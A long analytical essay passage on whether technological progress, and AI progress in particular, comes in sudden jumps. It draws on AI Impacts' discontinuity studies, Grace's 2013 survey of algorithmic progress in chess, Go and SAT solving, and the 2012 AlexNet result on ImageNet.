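Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook, used an example from nuclear physics to answer people who thought advanced AI was impossible or centuries away. On 11 September 1933, the physicist Ernest Rutherford told a meeting in Leicester that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was talking "moonshine". The next day, Leo Szilard thought of a neutron chain reaction while walking in London. Russell drew the lesson that an expert may call something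 impossible only hours before someone has the idea that makes it possible.

The episode is good evidence of a failed forecast, but Szilard's idea did not itself cause a discontinuity. No measure of explosive power or energy production rose in 1933. Szilard didn't know which element could sustain the reaction, and chemists in Berlin didn't discover uranium fission until the end of 1938. Grace wrote that physicists mostly came to believe nuclear weapons were plausible from about 1939. The jump in explosive power came in 1945, almost twelve years after Rutherford's speech. The evidence for that jump is the record of explosives, which doesn't depend on what Rutherford said about atomic power.

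Rutherford was also judging the methods he knew, not extrapolating a trend. Those methods used far more energy than they released, and he was right about them. His mistake shows that a leading expert can overlook a mechanism that nobody has thought of yet. It is weak evidence of how often this happens, because people remember the story for how quickly he was proved wrong. Estimating the frequency would require a list of similar denials, including the ones that held up.

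The physicist Szilard had more than a decade to prepare for the jump to nuclear weapons, which most people first heard of when it happened. He applied for a patent on the chain reaction in 1934 and arranged for the British authorities to keep it secret. The weapons arrived eleven years later. AI Impacts had a separate bounty for cases in which somebody acted against a risk at least fifteen years away, and gave the patent as a reasonably good example because Szilard may well have expected nuclear weapons to take that long.

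Russell's story therefore supports planning for advanced AI even when experts dismiss the possibility. It gives much less support to the premise that progress will be abrupt, because it doesn't show that the technology will arrive soon after the key idea.

### High-temperature superconductors

A superconductor is a material that loses all electrical resistance below a certain temperature. In January 2015, Grace reported that the discovery of a new class of materials in 1986 had raised the highest such temperature by about 150 years' worth of progress in one jump.

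AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature*, first published in 2020, splits this jump in two. In 1986, physicists found a ceramic that became superconducting at 35 kelvin (K, degrees above absolute zero), a discontinuity equal to 26 years of progress at the previous rate. In 1987, a related ceramic, YBa₂Cu₃O₇, reached 93 K, a discontinuity of 140 years. The record had risen from about 4 K in 1911 to 35 K in 1986, or 0.41 K a year, and at that rate the 58 K gained in 1987 would have taken about 141 years.

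The 1986 discovery surprised physicists more than its temperature suggests, because they had understood the accepted theory to rule out superconductivity above about 30 K and had not expected to find it in a ceramic. Grace judged that the discovery's 26-year discontinuity was not robust, because earlier progress had been uneven. The 1987 discovery was a robust discontinuity, but researchers already knew by then that this class of material was promising. The correction barely changes the total amount of sudden progress, but it does change how much warning there was, since anyone who understood the 1986 result had some months to anticipate a larger one.

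Progress also stayed faster after the 1987 jump. AI Impacts estimated that the rate rose from 0.41 K to 5.7 K a year.

### What the 2020 investigation found

By April 2020, AI Impacts had investigated 38 trends in about 21 areas of technology. Twenty of the trends had at least one discontinuity of ten years or more, and fifteen had one of at least a hundred. Altogether it counted 88 discontinuities, which came from 63 events. Ten of those events caused discontinuities that were both large and robust:

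| Year | Advance | Measure | Discontinuity in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 2650 BC | Pyramid of Djoser | Height of structures | Over 1,000 |
| 1858 | *Great Eastern*, a steamship | Size of ships | About 400 |
| 1858 | First working transatlantic telegraph cable | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| 1866 | Second working transatlantic telegraph cable | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| 1918 | Paris Gun, a German long-range gun | Altitude | 227 |
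| 1919 | First non-stop transatlantic flight | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 |
| 1931 | George Washington Bridge | Length of bridge spans | Over 100 |
| 1945 | Nuclear weapons | Explosive power per weight | About 7,000 |
| 1957 | First intercontinental ballistic missile | Speed of a weapon crossing the Atlantic | About 500 |
| 1987 | YBa₂Cu₃O₇ | Superconducting temperature | 140 |

In 2015, AI Impacts had only two good examples of such jumps, nuclear weapons and superconductors. Grace thought the warship data suggested that ship size followed a hyperbola. If it did, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 or 13 years ahead of the trend.

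Several of the jumps happened when steady progress passed a threshold. The Wright brothers' 1903 aircraft had a top speed of about 30 miles an hour, roughly the record average speed of an ocean liner six years later. It could not cross the Atlantic, so its speed didn't count towards the transatlantic record. Aircraft speed and range kept improving. When Alcock and Brown crossed without stopping in 1919, their average speed was about four times that of the fastest liner, so the record reflected sixteen years of improvement in aircraft all at once.

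Missiles passed a similar threshold. A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, so it must be very fast to travel far. Grace calculated that crossing the Atlantic requires about 7,000 knots, ignoring air resistance and the curvature of the Earth. The first missile that could make the crossing therefore had to be far faster than the aircraft of the time. She argued that the jump could have been predicted from rocket speeds, but not from the record for crossing the Atlantic alone.

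Other jumps depended more on what people wanted to build. The engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel apparently just thought that a ship as enormous as the *Great Eastern* would be a good idea. The ship never filled its cargo holds and lost money for years. The Paris Gun sent its shells about 25 miles high, while the previous record that AI Impacts knew of was about one mile. But the gun was inaccurate, carried a small payload, and served mainly to frighten Parisians. Such a gun may have been possible for some time before anyone thought it worth building.

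Discontinuities also tended to coincide with changes in the rate of progress. By Grace's quick count, 15 of the 38 trends had at least one relatively sharp change in rate, and in 14 of these a change coincided with a discontinuity. She warned that somebody should check the count before relying on it. If the pattern holds, a jump is a reason to expect more fast progress, which makes it more worrying for a safety researcher than its size alone would.

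### Important technologies without jumps

Whether the 1858 telegraph cable was a jump depends on the length of the message. It was revolutionary for short messages, since the fastest ships took over a week to carry one from New York to London. But the cable needed 16 hours to send 98 words, and according to Grace, a ship would have been faster for anything over about 1,400 words. When AI Impacts measured telecommunications by the amount of information people could send multiplied by the distance, it found no discontinuity of ten years or more between 1840 and 2015.

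Penicillin was a very important drug, but AI Impacts found no discontinuity of ten years or more in American deaths from syphilis between 1916 and 2015, or in the number of cases between 1941 and 2008. Deaths fell fastest slightly before penicillin could plausibly have been in wide use. From a tentative reading of the literature, Grace thought penicillin was not much more effective than the earlier drug for patients who took it, but it was far less unpleasant, so more patients were likely to complete treatment. Its advantages might show up in a measure that includes suffering and inconvenience, but no such data are readily available. Treatment was also already improving very quickly. Shortly before the earlier drug arrived, doctors still commonly used mercury.

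AI Impacts found no discontinuity of ten years or more in the particle energy reached by accelerators, or in either of two related measures. Jumps might seem likely in this field, since accelerators depend on large machines and new physics. But physicists build accelerators largely to reach higher energies, so these records fit Grace's suggestion that progress is smoother on measures that people directly try to improve.

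The wider results show the same pattern. The 16 trends that measured a feature of a product, such as the size of a ship, averaged 4.6 discontinuities each, compared with 0.7 for the other 22. The three trends that came closest to measuring overall value had none, but Grace noted that such trends were hard to measure, so jumps in them were more likely to be missed. Neither of the two AI trends, chess ratings and image-recognition errors, had a discontinuity of ten years or more.

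### How common jumps are

Twenty trends out of 38 is 53%, and the 12 trends with a large robust discontinuity make up 32%. Neither figure is an estimate for technology in general, because AI Impacts began with cases that it or other people thought might be discontinuous, and then chose measures for which it could find data. It therefore described its results as a "loose upper bound" on how often similar trends jump.

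Some features of the investigation have the opposite effect. AI Impacts examined some trends only for limited periods and may have missed jumps outside them. Old records are so sparse that AI Impacts could rarely tell whether an apparent jump was robust. The trends also overlap. Four of the ten events in the table came from three closely related measures of how fast people, messages and weapons could cross the Atlantic. A different choice of measures could easily have given these events less weight.

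The importance of jumps also depends on whether one counts how often they happen or how much progress they contribute. On average, a trend had about 0.001 large robust discontinuities a year, or one in a thousand years, so a large jump in any given year is usually unlikely. But these discontinuities supplied about 14% of all the progress in the average trend.

Later in 2020, Nuño Sempere, a forecaster who had also studied jumps in ship size, tried to avoid the selection problem by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology. The list's editors had presumably not chosen them for their jumps. He read briefly about each technology and judged whether it had a discontinuity. He thought 19 did, 13 might, and 18 probably did not. He called the discontinuities in 12 of the technologies (24%) big.

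Sempere then assumed that a thorough investigation would find about a third of the big discontinuities to be large and robust, which leaves 4 of the 50 technologies, or 8%. He rounded this to 10%. His assumption can be partly checked, because AI Impacts had studied seven of the technologies for which he considered a big discontinuity plausible. It had found discontinuities in three, all of them large and robust. Applying that ratio to his 12 big cases gives about five technologies, or 10%. Seven cases are too few to reliably distinguish a third from a half, but they make his figure look reasonable.

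To get a yearly rate, he excluded printing, which came centuries before the other cases, and measured how long each remaining technology took to have its large robust discontinuity, counting from 1750 or from the technology's start, if later. The average was 88 years, so he estimated a chance of about 1% a year for technologies that have one at some point. Multiplying this by the 10% of technologies that do gives about 0.1% a year for a technology chosen at random.

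AI Impacts' average is also about 0.1% a year, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. AI Impacts selected promising cases, which should make its rate too high, but some of its trends include long, poorly recorded early periods, which should make it too low. These two errors may have cancelled out. Sempere's starting date of 1750 avoids much of the early period, but his rate depends on his own quick judgments, and he suspected that his interest in discontinuities made him see too many.

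### From physical technologies to software

AI Impacts used the base rate as a starting point for its forecast about AI, which is reasonable. *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, which it wrote after 2016, reviews arguments that artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI with roughly the full range of human mental abilities) was especially likely to involve a jump. AI Impacts found none of them convincing enough to raise its expectations above the low rate for other technologies, though it called the matter an open question. Sempere raised his estimate for AI to a 30% chance of a large robust discontinuity at some point, and about 2% a year if there is one. He admitted he had no principled method for the adjustment.

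Whether the base rate applies to software depends on what caused the jumps in physical technologies. Thresholds like the one in transatlantic flight could easily occur in software. Suppose a translation program works a thousand times faster than a person but makes too many mistakes to be usable. Its accuracy improves slightly each year. When it becomes accurate enough, the record speed for acceptable translation jumps to the program's speed, although neither its speed nor its accuracy has jumped. As with the missiles, people who had followed the program's accuracy could have predicted this jump.

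Unusual spending decisions can also cause jumps in AI, since a company can suddenly buy far more computing power, much as Brunel built a far larger ship. But a record-breaking product may not be worth its cost, as with the *Great Eastern*.

The nuclear case is harder to apply to AI. Most of the jump is explained by the gap between chemical and nuclear energy, which physicists can measure. Nobody has measured a similar gap between today's algorithms and better ones, and much of the two sides' disagreement is about whether one exists. People who expect intelligence to follow from a few simple ideas think it does. AI Impacts replied that society has already invented many simple things, yet large discontinuities remain rare. This is a fair reply to the claim that simplicity usually causes jumps, but intelligence could still be one of the exceptions.

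Software is also much cheaper to copy than bridges or bombs. AI Impacts argued that this alone should not cause a jump. When a company releases a better audio player, millions of people can install it at once, but most of them already have one that is only slightly worse.

The speed of AI research also makes it hard to apply a yearly rate of discontinuities to AI. A rate of 0.001 large robust discontinuities a year implies only a 1% chance over ten years for a single benchmark. But AI Impacts also found that about 1.4% of new data points were large robust discontinuities. If a benchmark gets 20 new records in those ten years, that rate implies an average of 0.28 discontinuities, 28 times as many as the yearly rate implies. This second estimate is probably too high, because a field that improves quickly needs an enormous gain to get a hundred years ahead of its own trend. But the estimate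 still depends heavily on whether jumps become more likely with time or with the number of attempts.

The evidence from other technologies therefore moderately supports the claim that performance on a single task can jump, and suggests that such jumps should be uncommon on any particular measure. It provides little support for the claim that AI's abilities could jump across many tasks at once, since most of the large jumps affected a narrow measure such as height or the speed of a short message. It cannot test the claim about recursive self-improvement, because people did the research behind every technology in the sample. A safety researcher in 2016 had reason to assume a low rate of jumps by default, but also to drop that assumption fairly readily if the records of AI programs showed something different.

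## Progress in chess, Go and other algorithms before deep learning

Most of the jumps that AI Impacts collected came from physical technologies. For software, the main quantitative record that AI safety researchers had commissioned was Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, which MIRI released on 2 August 2013 and Grace last revised on 9 December. In its announcement, *"Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains" Released*, MIRI defined algorithmic progress as better performance on a fixed amount of computing hardware, and said it wanted the data to better understand how an intelligence explosion might unfold.

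### Sources and selection

Grace described her report as a collection of first glances. She looked at logic problems, board games, factoring large numbers, physics simulations, operations research (such as finding the best schedule or production plan) and machine learning. Her data came from competitions, rating lists, developers' tests of their own products and the recollections of people in each field.

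People tend to write about algorithms that have improved unusually fast, so Grace advised readers to treat many of her estimates as optimistic. She trusted competitions more than retrospective comparisons, because organizers choose the problems before they know which ones will become easy. But her physics figures came mainly from a 2004 report that argued for more support for large simulations. According to that report, better algorithms made one kind of simulation ten million times faster between 1970 and 1995, while better hardware made it a thousand times faster.

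This bias clearly inflates the speed of progress. It probably doesn't make progress look smoother than it was, since an algorithm that became famous for a big improvement may well have improved in a few big steps.

| Area | Rate of progress | Role of hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | About 50 Elo points a year over four decades | About half of the gain, very uncertain |
| Go | About one stone a year over three decades | About half of the gain |
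| Logic problems | 12–29% less time each year, 2007–2011 | Small, since the test computers were similar |
| Factoring | About 5.5 more digits a year over two decades | Unclear |
| Mixed integer programming | Speed roughly doubled every year | None, since the tests used modern hardware throughout |
| Physics simulations | Exponential growth in effective speed | About half of the gain |

Grace concluded that improvements were mostly incremental and formed a relatively smooth curve on the scale of years. Later researchers have treated her survey as partial. In *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve*, Thompson and Sherry (2022) drew on 57 textbooks and 1,137 research papers, and criticized earlier claims about algorithmic progress for often relying on inadequate data or narrow problems.

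### Separating software from hardware

Grace estimated that algorithms had contributed 50–100% as much as hardware, which implies that they supplied between a third and a half of all progress. AI Impacts repeated the estimate after 2016 in *Trends in algorithmic progress*, adding "with low confidence".

Improvements in speed multiply, so a fair comparison counts doublings. In one well-known example, a production-planning task became 43 million times faster in fifteen years. Faster processors contributed a factor of about 1,000, or 10 doublings, and better algorithms a factor of 43,000, or about 15 doublings. Measured this way, algorithms contributed about one and a half times as much as hardware. Grace thought that what appears to be the same example had very likely been chosen to show a large speedup.

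The split between hardware and software progress is easy to measure when someone runs old and new programs on the same computer. Otherwise, Grace had to estimate how much extra computing speed improves performance. For chess, she started from a 1970s experiment in which the computer scientist Ken Thompson played versions of his program Belle against each other. He found that looking one move further ahead added about 200 Elo points, with smaller gains once the program passed 2,000. Another estimate was that looking one move further ahead required six times the speed, so each doubling of speed added about 77 points at most.

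Other estimates were lower. Chess programmers on internet forums believed that doubling processor speed added about 60 points. Grace estimated from a change of test computers in 2008 that a doubling added only 0 to 30 points. If hardware doubled in speed every two years, the estimates together imply that it supplied anywhere from 0 to 39 of the 50 points gained each year, so "about half" is only a reasonable guess.

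Ratings from the Swedish Chess Computer Association (SSDF), which plays programs against each other on standard computers, allow a more direct check for recent years. The leading program on its list ran on the same type of computer from 2001 to 2007, but the top rating still rose from 2,709 to 2,935, or 38 points a year. A second list gives nearly the same rate, with the best program of early 2013 rated 256 points above the best program of 2006 on equal hardware. By then, software apparently accounted for more than half of the progress in chess.

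### Chess and the jump of 2008

Chess has the longest record in the report. One 1994 estimate put progress since 1960 at about 40 Elo points a year, and SSDF's list shows fairly smooth progress of 50 points a year between 1985 and 2007. But Grace found that nearly all the progress after 2006 seemed to come in one jump, around the release of the program Rybka 3 in 2008.

SSDF's top rating rose from 2,935 at the end of 2007 to 3,238 a year later. It had risen by about 57 points a year since 1984, so the 303-point gain equals 5.3 years of progress at the earlier rate. Subtracting the year that passed leaves a discontinuity of just over four years. AI Impacts also gives four years in *Historic trends in chess AI*. It made this calculation after 2016, but the ratings were public by 2009.

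Part of the jump came from a better computer. When SSDF added Deep Rybka 3, the version of the program that could use several cores, it also began testing on a faster machine with four processor cores. It later tested the program on the old machine too. ChessBase's *Rybka Fritz lead on the computer rating lists* reports that Deep Rybka 3 was 141 points stronger than the earlier Rybka 2.3.1 on the old machine, and gained another 161 points on the new one. Better software therefore explains slightly less than half of the jump. Two other rating lists that kept the same hardware also jumped at about that time, so the software gain was real.

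The software gain also took longer than the list suggests. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, Rybka 2.3.1 appeared in February 2007 and Rybka 3 in August 2008. A gain of 141 points would have taken 3.7 years at the earlier rate of 38 points a year from software. It took a year and a half, so the discontinuity was about two years.

People who followed computer chess closely had a little warning. In July 2008, Larry Kaufman, who worked on Rybka, posted that a test version led its predecessor by 110 points after 900 games, and that the goal had been a gain of 100. In *Impressive Preliminary Results of Rybka 3 by Larry Kaufman!*, a forum member called bob reasonably objected that playing a program against its own predecessor exaggerates the gain. If the two differ only in one piece of chess knowledge, the new version will sometimes win because of it, even though that knowledge might be almost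 useless against other opponents. But tests against two unrelated programs suggested an even larger gain of about 135 points.

Progress then nearly stopped. The top SSDF rating was 3,241 at the end of 2013, only three points higher than in 2008. Over the six years from the end of 2007, it rose by an average of 51 points a year, close to the usual rate. The jump had brought several years of progress forward without starting a faster trend. Someone who checked the list only in 2007 and 2013 would not have noticed it.

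The pause is also relevant to Hanson's argument that shared tools and ideas spread gains across a whole field. Robert Houdart said that his program Houdini, the top-rated one in 2013, would not have been nearly as strong without ideas from two open-source programs, Ippolit and Stockfish. Many people believed that open-source programs had caused a burst of progress, but Grace found no recent general improvement to credit to them. Her data ended too early to settle this. SSDF's top rating rose another 125 points by the end of 2016 on unchanged hardware, and Stockfish led the list at the end of 2015.

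Some of the sudden changes in these records don't reflect changes in how well the programs played. At the start of 2012, the best programs on one list all lost around 200 points at once, although nobody had withdrawn the older software. Grace inferred that the list's operators had adjusted their methods.

### Go before AlphaGo

Go programs were much weaker than chess programs relative to the best humans, but they also improved fairly steadily. Grace's estimate that they gained one stone a year combined several kinds of evidence. The best came from KGS, an internet server where programs played many games against people. The program Zen19 gained close to one dan a year there after it started playing in 2009. Estimates for earlier decades were mostly educated guesses by Go programmers. David Fotland, who wrote the program Many Faces of Go, warned that the early data were poor because programs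 rarely entered human tournaments and so had no proper ratings.

The Ing Challenge provides firmer evidence about the 1990s. computer-go.info's *1998 Ing Computer Goe Cup* describes how it worked. The winning program from a yearly computer tournament played three strong young players, who gave it a handicap. If it won at least two of the three games, its programmers received a prize, and the next prize required a smaller handicap. The challenge ran until 2000 and offered more than $1 million for winning a match without a handicap.

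Nobody came close to that prize. A table on Smart Games, Fotland's website, shows that programs won with a 17-stone handicap in 1991, with 15 and 13 stones in 1995, and with 11 stones in 1997 (the table counts extra moves, which are one fewer than the handicap stones). In 1998, according to results on computer-go.info, Many Faces of Go lost all three games with a nine-stone handicap. Grace put the average improvement at a bit under one stone a year, but the record improved by four stones in 1995 and not at all in some other years.

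The 1995 gain is weak evidence about how suddenly the Go program Handtalk had improved. According to an account on computer-go.info, Handtalk attempted the 15-stone prize after several other programs had failed. It was doing well when a reporter stepped on the power cord and shut down all the computers. The players restarted the games, and Handtalk won two of the three. It immediately tried again with 13 stones and again won two of three. The rules allowed progress only in steps of two stones, so a program improving by one stone a year would often appear to stand still and then leap. Luck also mattered, since a program with a 40% chance of winning each game would pass the test 35% of the time.

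A program's apparent strength also depended on how well its opponents knew it. Nick Wedd, who kept records of matches between people and programs on computer-go.info, warned that a person who practised against one program could improve by nine stones or more against it. In 1998, Jean-loup Gailly gave Handtalk a 20-stone handicap and won, although he was about ten grades weaker than the young players who had lost after giving it 13 stones. Gailly played the commercial version, which may have been weaker, but Wedd thought Gailly's long study of the program's weaknesses was probably more important.

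Extra hardware helped Go programs at least as much as it helped chess programs. By the time of Grace's report, the best Go programs chose moves largely by playouts, finishing the game many times with partly random moves to find which first moves won most often. Faster computers allow more playouts. In experiments with three Go programs, each doubling of computation added roughly 100 Elo points, which gives the faster copy about a 65% chance of beating the slower one. The gain shrank with each further doubling, so a thousandfold increase, or ten doublings, would probably have added less than 1,000 points.

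### Logic problems, factoring and planning

The most uneven progress in Grace's report was on Boolean satisfiability (SAT) problems. A SAT problem asks whether the variables in a logical formula can each be set to true or false so that the whole formula is true. Chip designers, for example, use SAT-solving programs to look for errors in circuits. Grace used 190,074 timings from the SAT competitions of 2007, 2009 and 2011.

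On average, industrial and handcrafted problems took 35% less time after two years, or 19% less per year. For randomly generated problems, the yearly reduction was 12% or 29%, depending on whether Grace looked at the quicker or the slower ones. (Her summary gives a lower range of 5–15% a year, which doesn't match her own tables.)

Results for individual problems varied widely around the averages. A given problem was about as likely to take a tenth of its earlier time as nine-tenths of it. About 6% hardly changed, and a few took two to ten times longer. Slow problems generally improved more. Those that had taken over 100 seconds improved by 24% a year, and those that had taken less than one second improved by 9%.

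The SAT researcher João Marques-Silva collected older timings that contain much larger jumps. One problem took 1,805 seconds in 1994 and 0.11 seconds in 1996, a speedup of more than 16,000 times. Another was still unsolved after 3,000 seconds in 1998, but took 2.9 seconds in 2001. No program he tested, including one from 2008, could solve a third problem. Marques-Silva chose these problems to illustrate fast progress, so the timings show that huge jumps happened but not how often. Grace also could not tell what hardware he had used.

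Progress in factoring looks smoother, but only because people put far more computation into it. Factoring a number means finding the prime numbers that multiply to give it, which becomes much harder as the number gets longer. The record rose from about 20 digits in the 1970s to 222 digits by 2010. The computing time used to set a record also grew about ten-thousandfold after 1990. Grace could not say how many of the extra digits came from better algorithms.

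Mixed integer programming finds the best values for many quantities at once when some of them must be whole numbers, such as the number of trucks to send to each warehouse. One company's software for this, CPLEX, became roughly twice as fast each year. Its developers tested versions released between 1991 and 2007 on the same 1,852 real-world problems, apparently on the same hardware. Some versions brought more than five times as much progress as others. Progress can also stall quickly. Algorithms for one type of linear programming, a related method, became 3,300 times faster in the years before 2004, and then improved little until 2011.

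### How smooth totals hide uneven parts

The more problems an average covers, the less it shows jumps on individual problems. For example, if the time needed for each of 200 SAT problems fell by a random amount between 0% and 100% every two years, the average reduction would nearly always be between 46% and 54%.

The averaging works only if the improvements are independent, because a new method that helped with most problems at once would move the average too. Something like this may have happened in SAT. The yearly reduction for industrial and handcrafted problems was 13% between 2007 and 2009, and 36% between 2009 and 2011. The later period had harder problems and a newer computer, but Grace thought the difference was probably too large to be due to the computer.

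A smooth total is therefore some evidence against jumps that affect many tasks together, but hardly any against jumps on single tasks, so it only partly supports the incremental premise. A smooth average would give useful warning if AI becomes dangerous through its average ability across many tasks. But if one ability is enough to make AI dangerous, such as finding flaws in other people's software, safety researchers would need to track that ability separately.

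Even then, the usual measurements might not show a jump coming. When a SAT program reaches its time limit, the competition records only that it failed, whether it needed another minute or another century. Weaker programs were publicly available years before the jumps that Marques-Silva recorded, as the incremental premise would predict, but nobody could have learned from a list of their failures how close they were to succeeding.

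### New methods and larger budgets

Grace's data could not show how a major change of method affects progress. Go programmers made one such change around 2006, when they began to replace hand-written rules with playouts, but the ratings from before then are too poor to show whether it caused a jump. Deep learning was too new in 2013 to have a long record, and Grace could report only its first striking result in image recognition.

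She also could not show what much larger investment would do. She listed fourteen Go programs whose developers she could identify. Individuals or pairs had written nine of them, including Zen, Crazy Stone and Many Faces of Go, and university groups the other five. The trend of one stone a year was thus largely the result of a few small teams with modest resources. It was a reasonable forecast of what such teams would do next, but gave little indication of what a wealthy company with dozens of researchers and far more computers could do.

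Hanson, who had seen a draft of Grace's report, suggested one way hardware could matter more than her estimates imply. In *Why Does Hardware Grow Like Algorithms*, a June 2013 post on the blog Overcoming Bias, he asked why hardware and algorithms had improved at such similar rates, even though huge companies make hardware in a highly coordinated way while "many small artisans" write algorithms and copy each other. He favoured the explanation that progress on good software ideas depends on better hardware. Researchers might need fast computers to explore new ideas, or might already know better algorithms that only help on larger machines.

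Hanson concluded that if improvements in algorithms depend on hardware, a program that rewrites its own code will soon run short of improvements unless it also gets more computing power, which makes huge gains from self-improvement less likely. This favours the incremental premise. He also made a testable prediction. Because computers were gaining speed mainly by doing more calculations in parallel, algorithms that could use parallel hardware should keep improving at the old rate, while those that had to work one step at a time should improve more slowly.

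The same explanation can also support the premise of abrupt progress. If fast computers make better algorithms possible, a company that suddenly buys far more hardware would gain both from the extra computing power and from the ideas it could now try. The records of programmers working alone or in pairs would not have shown either gain.

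## The deep-learning gains in image and speech recognition

By the end of 2016, researchers had several years of deep-learning results that were not available for Grace's 2013 survey. These results bear on Hanson's suggestion that researchers may already know better algorithms that help only on larger machines. The network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest was of a type that researchers had used since 1998 to read handwritten digits with an error rate below 1%.

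### The ImageNet contest and AlexNet

ImageNet is a collection of over 14 million hand-labelled photographs in nearly 22,000 categories. In 2010, its creators began a yearly contest that used 1,000 categories. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the rules. Each team received about 1.2 million labelled photographs to train its program, which then had to label new photographs whose correct labels the organizers kept secret. Each photograph had only one correct label, even if it showed several objects, so a program could give five labels. The top-5 error is the share of photographs for which all five were wrong. The contest's main predecessor, PASCAL VOC, had only 20 categories and fewer than 20,000 images in 2010.

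The winning programs of 2010 and 2011 first summarized each small patch of a photograph, for example by the directions of its edges, using procedures that researchers had designed by hand. A fairly simple program then learned which summaries went with which category.

Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered AlexNet in the 2012 ImageNet competition. It learned directly from the colours of the pixels, without hand-designed summaries of the image. AlexNet was a convolutional network, in which each unit receives numbers from only a small patch of the image, and copies of the unit with the same weights cover the other patches. If training produces a unit that responds to edges in one corner, its copies respond to edges in the rest of the image. Later layers combine these simple patterns into more complex ones. Sharing weights reduces the number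 a network needs, but AlexNet still had 60 million.

AlexNet's top-5 error was 16.4%. The next team's was 26.2%, slightly worse than the previous year's winner's. Luck can't explain the gap, since the organizers' 99.9% confidence interval for AlexNet ran from 16.0% to 16.8%. The Toronto team also won the contest's other task, in which a program had to mark where the object was as well as name it. Its error was 34.2%, against 50.0% for the next team.

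Yann LeCun, a pioneer of convolutional networks, wrote in a 2013 email that "the entire CV [computer vision] community was stunned". Grace printed the email in her survey. Google was stunned too, and bought the company that Hinton had formed with his students.

LeCun nevertheless considered the method old, calling it "my good old convolutional net" with "a few tricks". He gave most of the credit to very efficient code for graphics processors, chips that do many simple calculations at once. The team could train a network in about a week on a single machine, which left time to try many variations. LeCun said it spent eight months doing so.

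LeCun had some reason to stress the method's age, since it was largely his own. But Russakovsky and colleagues describe one of the tricks, dropout, as novel. Dropout switches off randomly chosen units during training so that the network can't depend too heavily on any one of them. LeCun's description still seems mostly right, since AlexNet combined a familiar kind of network with a few newer techniques, a large dataset, fast hardware and a lot of tuning.

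### The jump of 2012 on three scales

After 2016, AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* compared AlexNet with the trend of the two earlier contests. The best error had been 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011. Since AlexNet came one year after the last record, the calculation subtracts one year:

| Scale | 2010 | 2011 | 2012 | Discontinuity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate, in percentage points | 28.2 | 25.8 | 16.4 | 9.4 ÷ 2.4 − 1 = 2.9 years |
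| Halvings of the error rate since 2010 | 0 | 0.128 | 0.782 | 0.654 ÷ 0.128 − 1 = 4.1 years |
| Images per error | 3.55 | 3.88 | 6.10 | 2.22 ÷ 0.33 − 1 = 5.7 years |

AI Impacts rounds these to 3, 4 and 6 years, all below its ten-year threshold. It considers the second and third scales more plausible than the first, because cutting an error rate from 50% to 49% should be easier than cutting it from 2% to 1%.

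Some accounts give AlexNet's error as 15.3%, which the Toronto team achieved with additional entries trained on extra ImageNet photographs. Using that figure would raise the discontinuities to 3.4, 4.9 and 7.1 years, but 16.4% is fairer because the winners of 2010 and 2011 had only the standard training set.

The choice between these two figures matters much less than how short the earlier record is. Two contests provide only one yearly step, and AI Impacts calls the shape of the earlier trend "entirely ambiguous". The size of that step depended on which teams entered. A team led by the electronics company NEC won in 2010 with an error rate of 28.2%, and a Xerox team came second with 33.6%. If NEC had not entered, progress from 2010 to 2011 would have looked much faster, and AlexNet's discontinuity would have been between 0.2 and 1.5 years. If NEC had done slightly better, with an error rate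 of 27.0%, the discontinuity in images per error would have been about 12 years.

The organizers also replaced 321 of the 1,000 categories in 2011 and another 90 in 2012. Russakovsky and colleagues consider the results comparable because the contest stayed the same size. This is reasonable for a gain as large as AlexNet's, but the new categories could easily have affected the much smaller gain in 2011.

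On the plain error scale, even a program that made no errors would have been only 9.75 years ahead of the trend. AI Impacts' result is therefore weak evidence that progress in image recognition was smooth.

The other 2012 entries suggest where the field stood without AlexNet. A University of Tokyo team cut its error from 44.6% in 2010 to 36.0% in 2011 and 26.2% in 2012, almost matching Xerox's winning result from 2011. Xerox entered again in 2012 and had an error of 27.1%. Teams that used hand-designed summaries were catching up with the best earlier result of that kind, but none beat it. This suggests the older approach was running out of easy gains, although one year is too short to be sure.

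### A jump or a change of slope

*Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives a winning error of 3.57% for 2015. With the intermediate results, this extends the record to three years after AlexNet:

| Year | Winning error | Fall in percentage points | Fall as a share of the previous error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 28.2% | | |
| 2011 | 25.8% | 2.4 | 9% |
| 2012 | 16.4% | 9.4 | 36% |
| 2013 | 11.7% | 4.7 | 29% |
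| 2014 | 6.7% | 5.0 | 43% |
| 2015 | 3.57% | 3.1 | 47% |

In percentage points, 2012 looks like both a jump and a change of slope. The error rate fell about twice as much that year as in any other, and it fell more in each later year than in 2011. As a share of the remaining errors, however, the 2012 fall doesn't stand out from those that followed, and the falls of 2014 and 2015 were larger. The error rate halved about every 16 months from 2012 to 2015, whereas at the pace of 2010–2011 it would have taken almost eight years to halve.

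The proportional scale seems better here, for the reason AI Impacts gives, so the best description of 2012 is the first year of a faster trend. Researchers could not have known this in October 2012, but they could have worked it out by the end of 2015. The faster trend later weakened. The winning error rate in 2017 was 2.25%, which means the error rate was then taking about three years to halve.

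The faster trend came partly from extra effort, as the number of teams entering rose from six in 2012 to 24 in 2013 and 36 in 2014. Most of the new entries used deep convolutional networks, and nine teams beat AlexNet's score within a year. This fits Hanson's argument that good ideas spread. The Toronto team had a large lead in 2012, but its method was public and the lead lasted only until the next contest.

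The standard training set didn't change from 2012 to 2014, so more training data can't explain the progress in those years. The contest's object-detection task, in which programs had to find every object of certain kinds, did get more training data in 2014, and the best score almost doubled, from 22.6 to 43.9 out of 100. To separate the effect of the data from that of better methods, Russakovsky and colleagues looked at a team from the University of Amsterdam. Its 2013 program gained 3.7 points from the larger training set alone, and a better method then added almost six more. They concluded that most of the overall gain came from better algorithms. But their comparison didn't hold computing power constant, so some of what they call algorithmic progress may have depended on faster machines.

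### The plateau before deep learning

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, wrote in May 2012 that programs for vision and language tended to level off well below human ability, and that further improvement was usually very slow. He said there were important exceptions.

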